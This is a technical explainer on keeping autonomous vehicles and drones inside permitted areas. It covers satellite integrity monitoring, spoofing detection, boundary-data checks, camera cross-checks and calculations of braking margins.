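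The EGNOS integrity commitments also cover only GPS. Receivers can already check that a navigation message came from Galileo, the EU's satellite system, using a feature that has been operational since 2025 according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*, but the current EGNOS does not correct Galileo. The next version is meant to cover both systems. EUSPA's *EGNOS V3 site preparation and hosting contracts signed* reports that 25 countries have agreed to host its ground facilities, which are still to be built.

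European and US aviation authorities can approve a receiver design against a technical standard. The approval covers the equipment but not its installation, which needs separate approval. An approved receiver can perform badly if a roof-mounted laser scanner next to its antenna blocks part of the sky. Receivers for other markets may process EGNOS messages differently. EUSPA has not characterised their performance and warns that it is likely to differ from the published figures.

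The enforcer also needs the boundary as a list of coordinates. Neither the signal provider nor the receiver manufacturer is responsible for whether that boundary is in the right place.

### Why streets and yards fall outside the guarantee

The EGNOS figures assume a clear view of the sky down to 5 degrees above the horizon, which is reasonable for an aircraft but demanding on the ground. A building that rises 20 metres above the antenna breaks the assumption anywhere within about 230 metres. A vehicle in the middle of a street 20 metres wide, with such buildings on both sides, has a clear view to the sides only above about 63 degrees.

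Reflections are more dangerous than blocked sky, which at least visibly enlarges the bound or makes the receiver lose its position. A signal that bounces off a wall travels further than a direct one, so the satellite appears further away than it is. According to EUSPA, the resulting shift of tens of metres affects slow or stationary users more. These include a shuttle waiting at a stop.

EUSPA also says that degraded conditions of this kind do not compromise integrity. This statement seems to apply only to aviation users under the stated conditions, so a developer shouldn't carry it over to a street. The aviation standard allows less than a metre of error from reflections, which is enough for reflections off an aircraft's own body but not off an office block. If a reflected signal puts the position 30 metres off, the bound may barely change.

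Buildings along a street can also block the EGNOS broadcast, which comes from two satellites fixed above the equator, so they are low in the sky in northern Europe. The receiver can keep using the last corrections for a while, but then it has to use plain GPS. When it is first switched on, it may need up to five minutes to collect all the ionospheric data.

Freight yards have similar problems. Stacked containers block and reflect signals much as buildings do, but cranes move them every day, so a survey that finds good reception in one lane on Monday may no longer be valid on Thursday.

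The developer can measure errors on the actual route by comparing against a more accurate positioning system, and can use a larger allowance for reflections. This will improve the bound, but a few weeks of measurements can't establish that the error rate meets a target of one in ten million.

### Checking the boundary data

Even a perfectly accurate position gives no protection if the polygon (the closed outline of the permitted area) is wrong. *SAFEGUARD*, a later paper on the NASA device by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes the polygons as the most complex and error-prone part of the constraints an operator loads before a flight. The paper takes its checks from aviation, mainly from RTCA's DO-200B, a 2015 standard for processing aeronautical data that sets out seven quality characteristics. The errors in the table are invented examples.

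| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible error in a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How close a recorded value is to the true one | A surveyor places a corner 12 metres too far east |
| Resolution | How finely the data record a value | Rounding to a thousandth of a degree moves a corner by up to 55 metres north or south |
| Assurance level | Confidence that storage or transmission has not corrupted the data | One changed digit moves a corner by a kilometre |
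| Traceability | A record of changes that leads back to the originator | Nobody can find out who moved the line last month |
| Timeliness | Confidence that the data apply to the period of use | The vehicle loads last year's boundary |
| Completeness | Confidence that all the necessary data are present | The file omits an excluded school yard |
| Format | Whether the data follow the agreed structure | The software reads latitude as longitude |

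The assurance level can be 1, 2 or 3, with 1 giving the highest confidence. According to Young and colleagues, level 1 corresponds to software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous condition. They assumed level 1 for their research, but expect the requirement to vary with the risk of each mission.

A level 1 rating covers corruption during storage or transmission, not whether the line was correct to begin with. Suppose a regulator approves a district that ends at a river, but an employee accidentally draws the line along a road on the far bank, 150 metres further out. The file reaches the vehicle unchanged, the receiver is accurate to a metre, and the enforcer compares the position with the line correctly. The vehicle can still drive over the bridge and out of its approved district.

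Tests of the enforcer's software would not detect a misplaced boundary. Dill and colleagues tested their function for deciding whether a point is inside a polygon on a million random points, and it classified every one correctly. That is good evidence that the calculation is right, but the function would have passed the same test with the river boundary in the wrong place. Someone who did not draw the boundary has to compare it with the regulator's approval, and preferably take a receiver to several of the corners.

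The coordinate system also needs checking. EGNOS positions agree with the standard GPS coordinate system to within a few centimetres, but some older national maps differ from it by 100 metres or more. If the operator copies coordinates from such a map without converting them, the whole district shifts sideways but keeps its shape and size, so the mistake is easy to miss on a screen.

DO-200B is an aviation standard, but its seven characteristics apply just as well to a shuttle district. A road operator could adopt them without waiting for an equivalent road standard.

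### Choosing for a farm, a street and a warehouse

**A drone over farmland** should use satellite positioning with wide-area augmentation. Above the trees and barns, it has the open sky that the official figures assume, and a bound of about 11 metres is manageable over a field several hundred metres across. If the signal drops, the drone can land in the crop. Dill and colleagues argue that losing a drone over uninhabited land is mainly an economic problem, so frequent interruptions are more acceptable here than in a town.

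The drone is also the most likely to qualify for the aviation commitments, although the operator would have to confirm this with the aviation authority and fit an approved receiver. Many small drones carry cheaper, lighter equipment, and the published figures do not apply to it. The boundary data need the most attention where a mistake could cause serious harm. A polygon that borders a motorway should meet level 1, and the operator might add local radio along that side. A lower level may be enough where the polygon borders another wheat field.

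**A shuttle between tall buildings** can use road tags for permission to move because its route is fixed, and it should not rely on satellites for this. It may continue only while it reads the expected tags. If the tags are 20 metres apart and the wheel count is accurate to 2 per cent, the enforcer can brake when no tag has appeared after about 20.5 metres. A shuttle that turns off the route just after a tag can therefore travel that distance plus its stopping distance.

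This is acceptable between two continuous walls, where the shuttle cannot turn off. At a junction that leads out of the permitted area, the tags may have to be 2 or 3 metres apart. They should also cover the full width of the lane, or the shuttle will stop whenever it steers around a delivery van and misses a tag.

Local radio is the main alternative. It provides a continuous position, so the enforcer would detect a wrong turn sooner. But the walls that reflect satellite signals also reflect signals from lamp posts, so the operator would have to establish an error bound for that street. Tags need less analysis, and their most likely failure stops the shuttle. A satellite receiver can still be useful in open squares, but a good satellite position should not cancel a stop caused by a missing tag.

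**A vehicle in a warehouse** normally has no usable satellite signal, so the choice is between tags and local radio. Metal shelves block and reflect radio signals, and how they do so changes with the stock. A grid of floor tags is better for a hard boundary, such as the edge of a loading dock or an aisle reserved for people. At walking pace, with tags a metre apart, the vehicle can't go far between readings.

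No aviation certificate applies here, but the owner controls the whole site and can inspect every tag, which would be impossible on a public road. The table that links tag numbers to locations becomes part of the boundary data and needs the same checks as a polygon. If a contractor replaces two tags after a floor repair and swaps their numbers, the vehicle will still read both but will calculate that it is in the wrong aisle. After any floor work, someone should push a reader over the affected tags and check their numbers against the table before the vehicle runs again.

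## Detecting a reference that is wrong

A receiver computes its position error bound from assumed error sizes, so the bound can stay small while the position is far off. The enforcer needs other checks to detect errors that those assumptions do not cover.

### Absent, inaccurate and falsified positions

An external reference can be absent, inaccurate or falsified. If a tunnel blocks the satellite signals, or interference drowns them out (jamming), the receiver cannot compute a position, and the enforcer can respond at once. An inaccurate or falsified reference is harder to detect because the receiver keeps producing positions that look normal.

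Genuine signals can give inaccurate positions when they reflect off buildings or come from a faulty satellite. In *Galileo broadcast ephemeris and clock errors and observed fault probabilities for ARAIM*, Alonso Alonso found two faults with errors above about 40 metres in the Galileo satellites' broadcasts between August 2017 and July 2022, one lasting 30 minutes and the other 10. That is a good record, but a vehicle at 25 mph would travel nearly 7 kilometres during the shorter fault.

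Signals that imitate those of the satellites can give a receiver a false position, which engineers call spoofing. This can happen by accident. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation conference in Portland in 2017 where somebody failed to shut down a signal simulator properly. Phones within about 10 metres picked up its signals and reported the wrong date or time. In an experiment, researchers used spoofing to lead a driver following a phone's directions up to 1 kilometre away from the destination without the driver noticing.

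The European Commission (2025) reports that navigation users, including airlines, experience errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it. An enforcer can easily reject a position that puts a city shuttle in another country. A false position 60 metres further inside the district than the shuttle's true position is more dangerous, because it is plausible and makes the enforcer brake too late.

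### How a receiver checks its satellites against one another

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) is the standard way for an aircraft's receiver to detect a faulty satellite without help from the ground. It needs more satellites than the receiver needs to calculate its position.

1. The receiver computes the position that best fits the measured distances to all the satellites.
2. It calculates how far each satellite should be from that position and subtracts this from the measured distance. The difference is the residual.
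3. It combines the residuals into a single number, usually by dividing each by its normal error, squaring the results and adding them up.
4. It compares this number with a threshold. The designers choose the threshold so that normal errors exceed it only with a small stated probability, the false-alarm probability.
5. If the number is above the threshold, the receiver raises an alarm or tries to remove the faulty satellite.

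*Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* (Joerger and Pervan, 2016) illustrates the method with three measurements of one unknown quantity. As an invented example, suppose three instruments measure a vehicle's distance to a gate as 40, 40 and 52 metres, each with a normal error (standard deviation) of 1 metre. The best fit is the average, 44 metres, so the residuals are −4, −4 and +8. The square root of the sum of their squares is 9.8, which is above the threshold of 4.8 for a false-alarm probability of one in 100,000, so the test raises an alarm.

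The receiver can then leave out each measurement in turn. Without the third, the other two agree. Without the first or the second, the remaining two differ by 12 metres. The third measurement is therefore probably the faulty one, and the receiver can exclude it and use 40 metres. With only two instruments, reading 40 and 52 metres, the receiver could detect the disagreement but could not tell which instrument was wrong.

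Estimating one unknown therefore takes one measurement, detecting a fault takes two, and excluding it takes three. Computing a position from satellites takes four measurements, so, as Joerger and Pervan note, a receiver needs five satellites to detect a single faulty one and six to exclude it. In a street where buildings leave only five in view, the receiver can detect the fault but cannot correct the position.

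Solution separation, the other main form of RAIM, also works by leaving out measurements. The receiver computes one position from all the satellites and others from subsets, and raises an alarm if these positions are too far apart. In the gate example, leaving out the faulty instrument moves the answer by 4 metres, while leaving out either of the others moves it by only 2.

If the receiver excludes the wrong satellite, it keeps using the faulty one without raising an alarm. Joerger and Pervan show that exclusion reduces the risk of an interruption but raises the integrity risk. Aircraft designers may need to accept this, because a receiver that uses four satellite systems can have 25 to 35 satellites in view, and more satellites mean more faults that could interrupt an approach. A slow shuttle that can stop safely has less need for exclusion, so its enforcer could treat any detected fault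 as a lost position.

The test can pass even when a satellite is faulty. Navipedia's *RAIM Fundamentals* (2011) explains that a 1-metre error in the distance to one satellite may shift the position by 2 metres, while the same error for another satellite shifts it by half a metre. The most dangerous satellite is the one whose errors move the position a lot but add little to the residuals. RAIM computes its error bound for a fault in that satellite.

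Inside GNSS's *GPS EASY Suite II* sorts the outcomes by whether the position error exceeds the bound and whether the residual exceeds the threshold. A false alarm occurs when the residual exceeds the threshold but the position error is within the bound. In a missed detection, the position error exceeds the bound while the residual stays below the threshold. This is the dangerous outcome for an enforcer because the vehicle continues without responding to the error.

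Classic RAIM assumes that at most one satellite is faulty. In a street, however, a single glass facade can reflect the signals of several satellites, and the resulting errors may partly agree. A complete set of false signals can agree perfectly, and Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues point out in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) that such a set can pass residual-based checks. RAIM is therefore good at finding one bad satellite but offers much less protection against spoofing, so an enforcer also needs to compare the satellite position with a source that does not rely on satellites.

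### How large an error two sources can hide

Suppose an enforcer measures the distance to a depot gate with a satellite receiver and with a local radio system. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, with standard deviations of 1 metre and 2 metres. The enforcer raises an alarm if the two measured distances differ by too much.

The variances of independent errors add, so the standard deviation of the difference is the square root of 1² + 2², or about 2.24 metres. In a normal distribution, one value in 100,000 lies more than 4.42 standard deviations from the mean in either direction. For a false-alarm probability of one in 100,000, the threshold is therefore 4.42 × 2.24, or about 9.9 metres.

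Suppose one source develops a constant error of 9.9 metres, so that the average difference equals the threshold. Random errors then push the difference above the threshold only half the time, so each test has a 50 per cent chance of missing the fault. For a test to catch a fault 99.9 per cent of the time, the average difference must be another 3.09 standard deviations, or 6.9 metres, above the threshold, which requires a fault of about 16.8 metres.

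| Constant error in one source | Chance that a single test raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.5% |
| 9.9 m | 50% |
| 13 m | 92% |
| 16.8 m | 99.9% |

These figures are the same whichever source is at fault. A working satellite receiver with a standard deviation of 1 metre would almost never be more than 5 or 6 metres off. If it fails, however, the comparison reliably detects the failure only when the error reaches 16.8 metres, because the less precise source limits how small a fault the enforcer can detect.

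The false-alarm probability applies to each test, and an enforcer that runs ten tests a second would run 360,000 in a ten-hour shift. If successive errors were independent, the operator could expect between three and four false alarms per shift. In practice, errors a tenth of a second apart are similar, so there would be fewer separate alarms. Lowering the probability to one in 100 million would reduce the expected number to about one in 280 shifts, but it would also raise the threshold to 12.8 metres. A fault would then have to reach 19.7 metres for the same 99.9 per cent chance of detection.

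Real errors may also not follow the bell curve, and sources that share a cause of error are not independent. Two satellite receivers on the same roof could both accept the same false signals and agree to within a metre. Comparing them would then not detect the error, however low the threshold.

A difference between two sources does not show which one is wrong, but the enforcer may not have to identify it. It can use the shorter of the two distances to the gate. If one source is working normally, a large error in the other then cannot cause the vehicle to pass the gate, although it may stop the vehicle too early. The alarm is still useful because it alerts the operator to repair the faulty source before the second one also fails.

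### What authenticated Galileo messages prove

Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), the Galileo feature mentioned earlier, lets a receiver check where a navigation message came from. The EU declared it operational on July 24, 2025. Each protected message comes with a short code computed from its contents and a secret key, which the system publishes later. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a chain with an official digital signature, then recomputes the code and checks that it matches the one it received. A forger can't use a published key because receivers no longer accept it for new messages.

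According to the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025), a match gives assurance that the message came from Galileo and that nobody has modified it. The receiver must verify at least 40 bits of code for each set of data, so a random guess would succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

But OSNMA does not authenticate the signals' arrival times, which the receiver also needs to calculate its position. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026), a paper on simulating Galileo's next authentication service, notes that signals with authentic OSNMA data can still produce a false position. EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* states that OSNMA makes spoofing significantly harder but does not prevent spoofing or jamming.

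Part of that difficulty comes from the unpredictable bits in the codes. Seco-Granados, Gómez-Casco and López-Salcedo (2020), in *Detection of Replay Attacks to GNSS based on Partial Correlations*, found that imitating these bits slightly distorts the signal, and that their best detector picked up the distortion with high probability. The method requires the receiver to be already tracking the real signals with a fairly good view of the sky, so it is less suitable for a shuttle that starts up between tall buildings.

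Authentication does not establish accuracy either. OSNMA authenticates messages even from satellites marked "unhealthy", so the receiver has to check that status separately. OSNMA is also too slow to serve as an alarm for a moving vehicle. The service aims to provide newly authenticated data every 30 seconds, or every 240 seconds for receivers with less accurate clocks. At 25 mph, a vehicle covers about 335 metres in 30 seconds.

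The service terms limit OSNMA to uses that do not affect human safety, unless certified or legally approved systems complement it. The EU does not certify OSNMA receivers and has no current plans to. A developer can reasonably include the OSNMA check, since a failed authentication is a good reason to stop trusting the position, but a successful one should not reduce the error bound or cancel another alarm.

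Galileo's Signal Authentication Service is meant to close the gap in ranging, the measurement of distances from arrival times. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) reports that internal tests began on December 3, 2025. The programme aimed to encrypt the necessary signal on all but three older satellites within 2026. The service definition classifies the service as authenticating both data and ranging, but not in real time, so it will confirm a position only after the fact. The Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) describes plans for OSNMA to authenticate GPS navigation data as well.

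### What wheels and motion sensors can contradict

Wheel sensors count turns, and inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. The enforcer can use these measurements and the last known position to predict where the vehicle should be at the next satellite fix. If the fix lies far from the prediction, something is wrong. Engineers call the difference the innovation and test it against a threshold much like the one in the depot example. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) describes how other researchers have extended RAIM in the same way, by adding inertial, cellular or Wi-Fi measurements to the satellite distances.

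Comparing the satellite position with the wheel count and motion sensors works well for detecting sudden errors. If the position jumps 30 metres between fixes a tenth of a second apart, neither the wheel count nor the motion sensors will show a matching movement.

A slow error is much harder to detect. Suppose the satellite position drifts forward by 10 centimetres a second. After five minutes it is 30 metres off, but each fix differs from the last by only a centimetre more than it should. Comparing the satellite position with the wheel count over the whole five minutes does not help much, because the vehicle has travelled about 3,350 metres and a wheel count accurate to 2 per cent could be off by 67 metres. The drift stays smaller than the possible wheel error however long the enforcer waits.

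The comparison improves when the vehicle stops. Wheel error grows with distance travelled, so it stays constant during a one-minute stop, while the false position moves another 6 metres. An enforcer could therefore check for drift whenever the vehicle stops at a traffic light, but this check would miss an error that grows only while the vehicle is moving.

Many positioning systems also weaken the check by using satellite fixes to correct their motion sensors. A slowly drifting fix then pulls the prediction along with it, and the innovation stays small. To avoid this, the enforcer should keep at least one prediction that recent satellite fixes have not corrected, although its error will grow over time.

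Better monitors can detect some slow errors. Aldeen and colleagues report that a 2024 inertial monitor by Kujur and colleagues, which adds up small discrepancies over time, could detect deviations of centimetres in less than 60 seconds. They also cite FusionRipper, a 2020 attack that misled positioning software from production autonomous vehicles without triggering the software's internal consistency checks. Adding sensors therefore does not guarantee detection, particularly if the software combines their readings into one estimate before checking whether they disagree.

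### A test of a camera as cross-check

Aldeen and colleagues instead compared the manoeuvre implied by the satellite positions with the one implied by the vehicle's camera and motion sensors. They used two vision-language models, which are learned models that take images and text together. The models received four seconds of images along with the changes in speed, forward acceleration and turning rate, and classified the vehicle as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopped.

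The team trained the models on 820 short clips from Tokyo and tested them on separate drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, where cars drive on the other side of the road. The models classified 23 to 32 per cent of the manoeuvres correctly before this training and 95 per cent after it. Accuracy was still 82 to 86 per cent without the images, so most of it came from the speed and motion data.

For the spoofing tests, the team altered the recorded satellite coordinates but left the images and motion data unchanged. The table gives the results for both models.

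| False position | Cases | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a turn in the opposite direction | 10 turns | 10 by both models |
| Moves while the vehicle stands still | 20 four-second windows | 20 by both models |
| Stays frozen while the vehicle moves | 60 four-second windows | 56 by one model, 53 by the other |

The results are promising for errors that imply a plainly different manoeuvre, but the samples are small. A detector that missed a quarter of all wrong turns would still have about a 6 per cent chance of catching ten out of ten. The windows can also overlap, so the 60 windows are not all independent trials. The team changed coordinates instead of exposing a receiver to false signals, so the test did not cover how a real receiver reacts. Argo and colleagues have released recordings of smartphones exposed to false signals over the air, which could support more realistic tests, at least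 for phones.

Slow drift was outside the main scope of the test. The detector would probably accept a false position that stays 20 metres to one side of the vehicle, because it implies the same turns and stops. For a hard boundary, such a shift can matter more than a false left turn. The detector may also raise false alarms, since the trained models misclassified about 5 per cent of the manoeuvres.

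In the frozen-position test, the system first compares the speed implied by the satellite positions with the speed from the vehicle's own sensors. If they keep disagreeing, the learned model has to confirm the vehicle's motion from the images. In most of the missed windows, the model wrongly classified a moving vehicle as stopped. In an enforcer built this way, a learned model's mistake could suppress a correct alarm from a simple speed comparison. It would be safer to let either the speed comparison or the model raise the alarm alone.

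### Why perception should only restrict movement

Cameras can detect some errors that satellite positioning and wheel sensors cannot. If the satellite position puts a shuttle on a riverside road but the camera shows a street with shops on both sides, the mismatch is a good reason for the enforcer to slow or stop the shuttle. Learned perception can therefore be a useful cross-check, provided it can only restrict movement. A camera image should never allow the vehicle to continue when the reference is missing or puts the vehicle at the boundary.

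An invented example shows the effect of this rule. Suppose there are a million demands, meaning occasions on which the learned controller would cross the boundary if the enforcer did not act. On ten of them, the reference is wrong without warning and the enforcer fails to brake. If a camera check catches half of these errors, five crossings remain. But if the camera check can also cancel a stop, and does so wrongly once in every 1,000 demands, it would cause about 1,000 crossings when the reference was right.

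Even one wrong cancellation in 1,000 is probably optimistic, because demands often arise from a mistake in the vehicle's perception. If the controller has taken a wrong street because it recognised the wrong buildings, a check based on the same images and a similar model is likely to make the same mistake and approve the route. Aldeen and colleagues also warn that vision-language models share the overconfidence described earlier.

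Designers can test a camera's output for consistency, but passing the test does not justify letting the camera permit movement. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) applies a RAIM-style residual test to a camera that estimates an aircraft's position and orientation during landing. Each recognised point on the runway provides two image coordinates. Position and orientation have six unknowns, so four points provide two more measurements than needed. If the vision model misplaces one point, the residual may reveal the error. But the paper notes that a fault may remain even when the test passes. For example, if the model matched all the points to the wrong runway of the same shape, they could still agree with one another and pass the test.

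The rule also applies to the error bound, which should stay the same when the camera agrees with the satellite position. Reducing the bound would be a form of permission too, because it would let the vehicle drive closer to the boundary, into space that the reference alone does not allow.

A restrict-only camera will sometimes stop the vehicle unnecessarily, which can be dangerous in a live traffic lane. The developer can reduce this risk with a gradual response, for example by lowering the speed at the first disagreement and stopping only if it persists. If the camera caused the stop, the vehicle can move on once the disagreement ends, as long as the reference has remained valid. If the reference caused the stop, a clear camera image should not restart the vehicle.

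## Calculating the margin inside the boundary

The margin is the distance from the hard boundary at which the enforcer must brake. It must be large enough to keep the vehicle from crossing the boundary, but any extra distance denies the operator area that the vehicle has permission to use.

### Four distances to add up

The district-line example added an error bound to a stopping distance. The full margin also allows for errors in the boundary data:

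margin = position error bound + boundary-data error + speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking deceleration)

The boundary-data error allows for a map that places the boundary too far out. The reaction time runs from the moment the reported position was correct until the brakes reach full force. The last term is the braking distance at constant deceleration. A vehicle with speed v and deceleration a stops after v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2a).

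Suppose a vehicle drives straight at the boundary at 15 metres a second (about 34 mph).

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Position error bound | From the receiver | 5 m |
| Boundary-data error | From the survey | 0.5 m |
| Reaction | 15 × 0.5 s | 7.5 m |
| Braking | 15² ÷ (2 × 5 m/s²) | 22.5 m |
| Margin | | 35.5 m |

This assumes a steady speed and a level road. If a faulty controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during the reaction time, the vehicle needs another 3.4 metres. A 10 per cent downhill slope reduces the braking deceleration by about 1 m/s² and adds 5.6 metres. The developer also has to add the distance from the receiver's antenna to the front bumper.

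Drone operators use a similar sum. *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), places a "contingency volume" around the normal flight area. The volume's outer limit should include margins for system and operational errors. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows guidance from the German aviation office, adds errors in satellite positioning, position holding and maps to the reaction and braking distances. It calculates deceleration from the drone's tilt angle during braking, so a 30-degree tilt gives about 5.7 m/s². For road vehicles, *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) bases emergency braking for obstacles on speed, a time reserve, the available deceleration and a safety buffer.

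When a person has to respond, the reaction term can exceed all the others. *How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025), from the Swiss aviation office FOCA, gives 5 seconds as a typical reaction time for a remote pilot avoiding other aircraft. At 15 metres a second, the drone travels 75 metres in that time, ten times the distance in the example. *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) allows 20 seconds for decisions at 128.6 metres a second, which gives a buffer of 2,572 metres without any braking distance.

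Developers need to measure reaction time and braking under bad conditions. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) tested a radio-based boundary on a real automated guided vehicle, which had to stop no more than 30 centimetres past a virtual line. The team ran nine set-ups 50 times each and measured where the vehicle stopped. In two set-ups it stopped on average about 37 and 35 centimetres before the danger zone. But running a server on the vehicle caused extreme outliers and large encroachments, as did combining a higher speed with less frequent position updates. A hard boundary has to hold in the worst run, so the formula must use the longest reaction time that can occur, including when the computer is busy.

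The assumed braking deceleration can be wrong too. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the tested vehicle reacted within 1.5 seconds in 82 of 102 collision runs, but it mostly braked at 0.5 m/s² or less, however hard it needed to brake. At 0.5 m/s², stopping from 15 m/s takes 225 metres. The weak braking came from the driving system, not an enforcer, but it is a good reason to measure the deceleration a stop command actually produces.

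### When the warning comes six seconds late

The 35.5-metre margin is enough only if the error bound is valid. With a time to alert of six seconds, the vehicle can travel up to 90 metres from its last correctly reported position before the receiver raises an alarm, however large the position error is. If nothing else measures the vehicle's motion, the developer has to add up to 90 metres, for a total margin of up to 125.5 metres.

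Wheel measurements can remove most of this addition. The enforcer stores its fixes and relies only on one that is at least six seconds old and has not led to an alarm. It then adds the distance measured by the wheels since then. If the wheel count is accurate to 2 per cent, the error over 90 metres is at most 1.8 metres, so the margin grows only from 35.5 to 37.3 metres.

The wheel count gives distance but not direction. If the enforcer treats a vehicle driving parallel to the boundary as heading outward, it will brake the vehicle unnecessarily. A gyroscope can supply the direction, but a heading error of 2 degrees shifts the calculated position sideways by about 3 metres over 90 metres.

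Slippery roads are a bigger problem, because a locked wheel stops turning and the wheel sensors miss the distance the vehicle slides. The enforcer can compare their readings with those of an acceleration sensor and return to the full 90-metre allowance if they disagree. None of this helps with a wrong position that never triggers an alarm, which the developer has to accept as part of the reference's integrity risk.

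### Speed, grip and the width of the area

The table uses the same errors and reaction time throughout, with different speeds and decelerations. The three decelerations are illustrative values for a dry road, packed snow and ice.

| Speed | Dry road (5 m/s²) | Packed snow (2.5 m/s²) | Ice (1 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 10.5 m | 13 m | 20.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 20.5 m | 30.5 m | 60.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 35.5 m | 58 m | 125.5 m |
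| 20 m/s | 55.5 m | 95.5 m | 215.5 m |

At 5 metres a second on a dry road, position and data errors make up more than half the margin, so slowing down further gains little. At 20 metres a second, braking makes up almost three quarters of the margin, and the condition of the road matters much more.

A satellite receiver cannot measure grip. The simplest solution is to plan for the most slippery road that the ODD allows, though this wastes space on dry days. The developer can also exclude ice from the ODD and use weather warnings to close the district. As with camera checks, the vehicle's own estimate of grip should only be used to lengthen the planned margin.

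In a narrow area, the margins from opposite sides can meet in the middle. If the enforcer uses only the speed and the distance to the nearest edge, it must treat the vehicle as heading straight for that edge. At 15 metres a second on a dry road, the vehicle then needs a strip more than 71 metres wide. In a yard 60 metres wide, it can drive along the middle at about 13 metres a second on dry ground and just under 10 on packed snow. In a street 20 metres wide, the limit is 4.7 metres a second. A strip 11 metres wide or less leaves no room, because position and data errors take up 5.5 metres on each side even when the vehicle is stationary.

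The enforcer can recover some of this space by accounting for the direction of travel. At 15 metres a second and an angle of 10 degrees to the edge, the vehicle moves only 5.2 metres closer to the edge while it reacts and brakes. Adding the errors gives a margin of 10.7 metres instead of 35.5. But a faulty controller may turn towards the edge during the reaction time, so the enforcer also has to allow for how sharply the vehicle can turn. In strips narrower than 11 metres, only a more precise reference will help.

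The developer can also use the formula to calculate a maximum speed for each distance from the boundary, much like a railway braking curve. At 20 metres on a dry road, the limit would be 9.8 metres a second. The enforcer could then slow the vehicle gradually instead of stopping it at the first breach of the margin.

### Signed distance to a polygon

A real permitted area may have dozens of edges and corners, but the signed distance expresses the margin as a single number. This is the distance from the current position to the nearest point on the boundary, positive inside the area and negative outside. An enforcer can calculate it in three steps.

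1. For each edge of the polygon, it finds the point closest to the vehicle and measures the distance to that point.
2. It keeps the smallest of these distances.
3. It draws a line from the vehicle in any direction and counts how many edges the line crosses. An odd number means that the vehicle is inside, and an even number that it is outside.

In a rectangular yard of 100 by 60 metres, a vehicle might be 20 metres from the west side, 80 from the east, 25 from the south and 35 from the north. Its signed distance is +20 metres. If it drives 3 metres out through the west gate, the signed distance is −3 metres.

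The enforcer can compare the signed distance with the margin and brake when the distance becomes too small. NASA's Safeguard also places boundaries that trigger action inside the hard boundary. The signed distance increases fastest in the direction away from the nearest edge, so it can also help an enforcer decide which way to steer.

### Limiting how fast the distance may shrink

Braking at a fixed margin can stop a vehicle that needed only a slight steering correction. Yu and Scheidegger designed PCARNN-DCBF to keep a vehicle inside a polygon with the smallest possible correction. DCBF stands for "discrete control barrier function".

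A control barrier function is a number that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, combined with a rule limiting how fast it may fall. Here the number is the signed distance to the boundary. In the standard setting, the vehicle may use up at most 40 per cent of its remaining distance every 0.3 seconds, so it has to approach the boundary more and more slowly. A vehicle 20 metres away must still have at least 12 metres left 0.3 seconds later, and a vehicle 2 metres away must have at least 1.2. The designers can also set a fixed minimum distance.

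In each control cycle, the system works as follows.

1. It takes the steering and acceleration that the controller intends and predicts where they will put the vehicle in 0.3 seconds.
2. If the predicted distance satisfies the rule, it changes nothing.
3. Otherwise it predicts how slightly different steering, or full braking, would change that distance.
4. It solves a small optimisation problem to find the steering and braking closest to the controller's intention that satisfy the rule, within the limits of what the vehicle can do.
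5. If it finds no solution, it brakes fully.

The optimisation also allows solutions that fall short of the rule, at a high penalty. In theory, it should therefore almost always return a solution, and the emergency braking in the last step may rarely start. An enforcer for a hard boundary would be safer if any shortfall triggered full braking.

The 0.3-second prediction is also too short to guarantee a stop. At 15 metres a second, the vehicle covers 4.5 metres in that time, which is 40 per cent of 11.25 metres. If it drives straight at the edge and the fixed minimum is small, the system first intervenes about 11 metres away, but the vehicle needs 22.5 metres to stop when braking at 5 m/s². A vehicle that satisfies the rule now may therefore be unable to satisfy it later. Yu and Scheidegger acknowledge that they chose the prediction time and the rule by engineering judgement and did not prove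 that a solution always exists. The margin formula avoids this problem because it includes the whole stopping distance.

Steering makes up for some of the late response when the vehicle approaches the boundary at a shallow angle. At 15 m/s and 20 degrees to the boundary, a turn with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² needs 2.7 metres of room, while braking at 5 m/s² needs 7.7 metres. Steering needs less room than braking at angles below about 53 degrees.

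### How the learned model performed in the simulator

The system needs a model of how the vehicle responds to steering and braking to make its predictions. Yu and Scheidegger start with a "bicycle model", a set of physics equations that treats the two wheels on each axle as one. A neural network then learns corrections for effects that the equations miss, such as the shift of weight between wheels. In the combined model, the effect of each command is proportional to its size, which keeps the optimisation small and fast.

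The team tested the system in the CARLA driving simulator, with an electric Audi e-tron in 397 scenarios and a petrol Lincoln MKZ in 258. Without intervention, the Audi would have left the area in 145 of its scenarios and the Lincoln in 98. The team kept only scenarios in which full braking from the start would have stopped the car inside the area, so every exit was preventable.

The paper uses three measures. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which the system intervened. The closest approach is the median, over all runs, of the car's smallest distance to the boundary; a small positive value means the system kept the car inside without stopping it too early. The main score, CF1, is the F1 score multiplied by the share of correctly timed interventions that kept the car inside. F1 is a standard measure from 0 to 1 that falls with missed exits and with false alarms.

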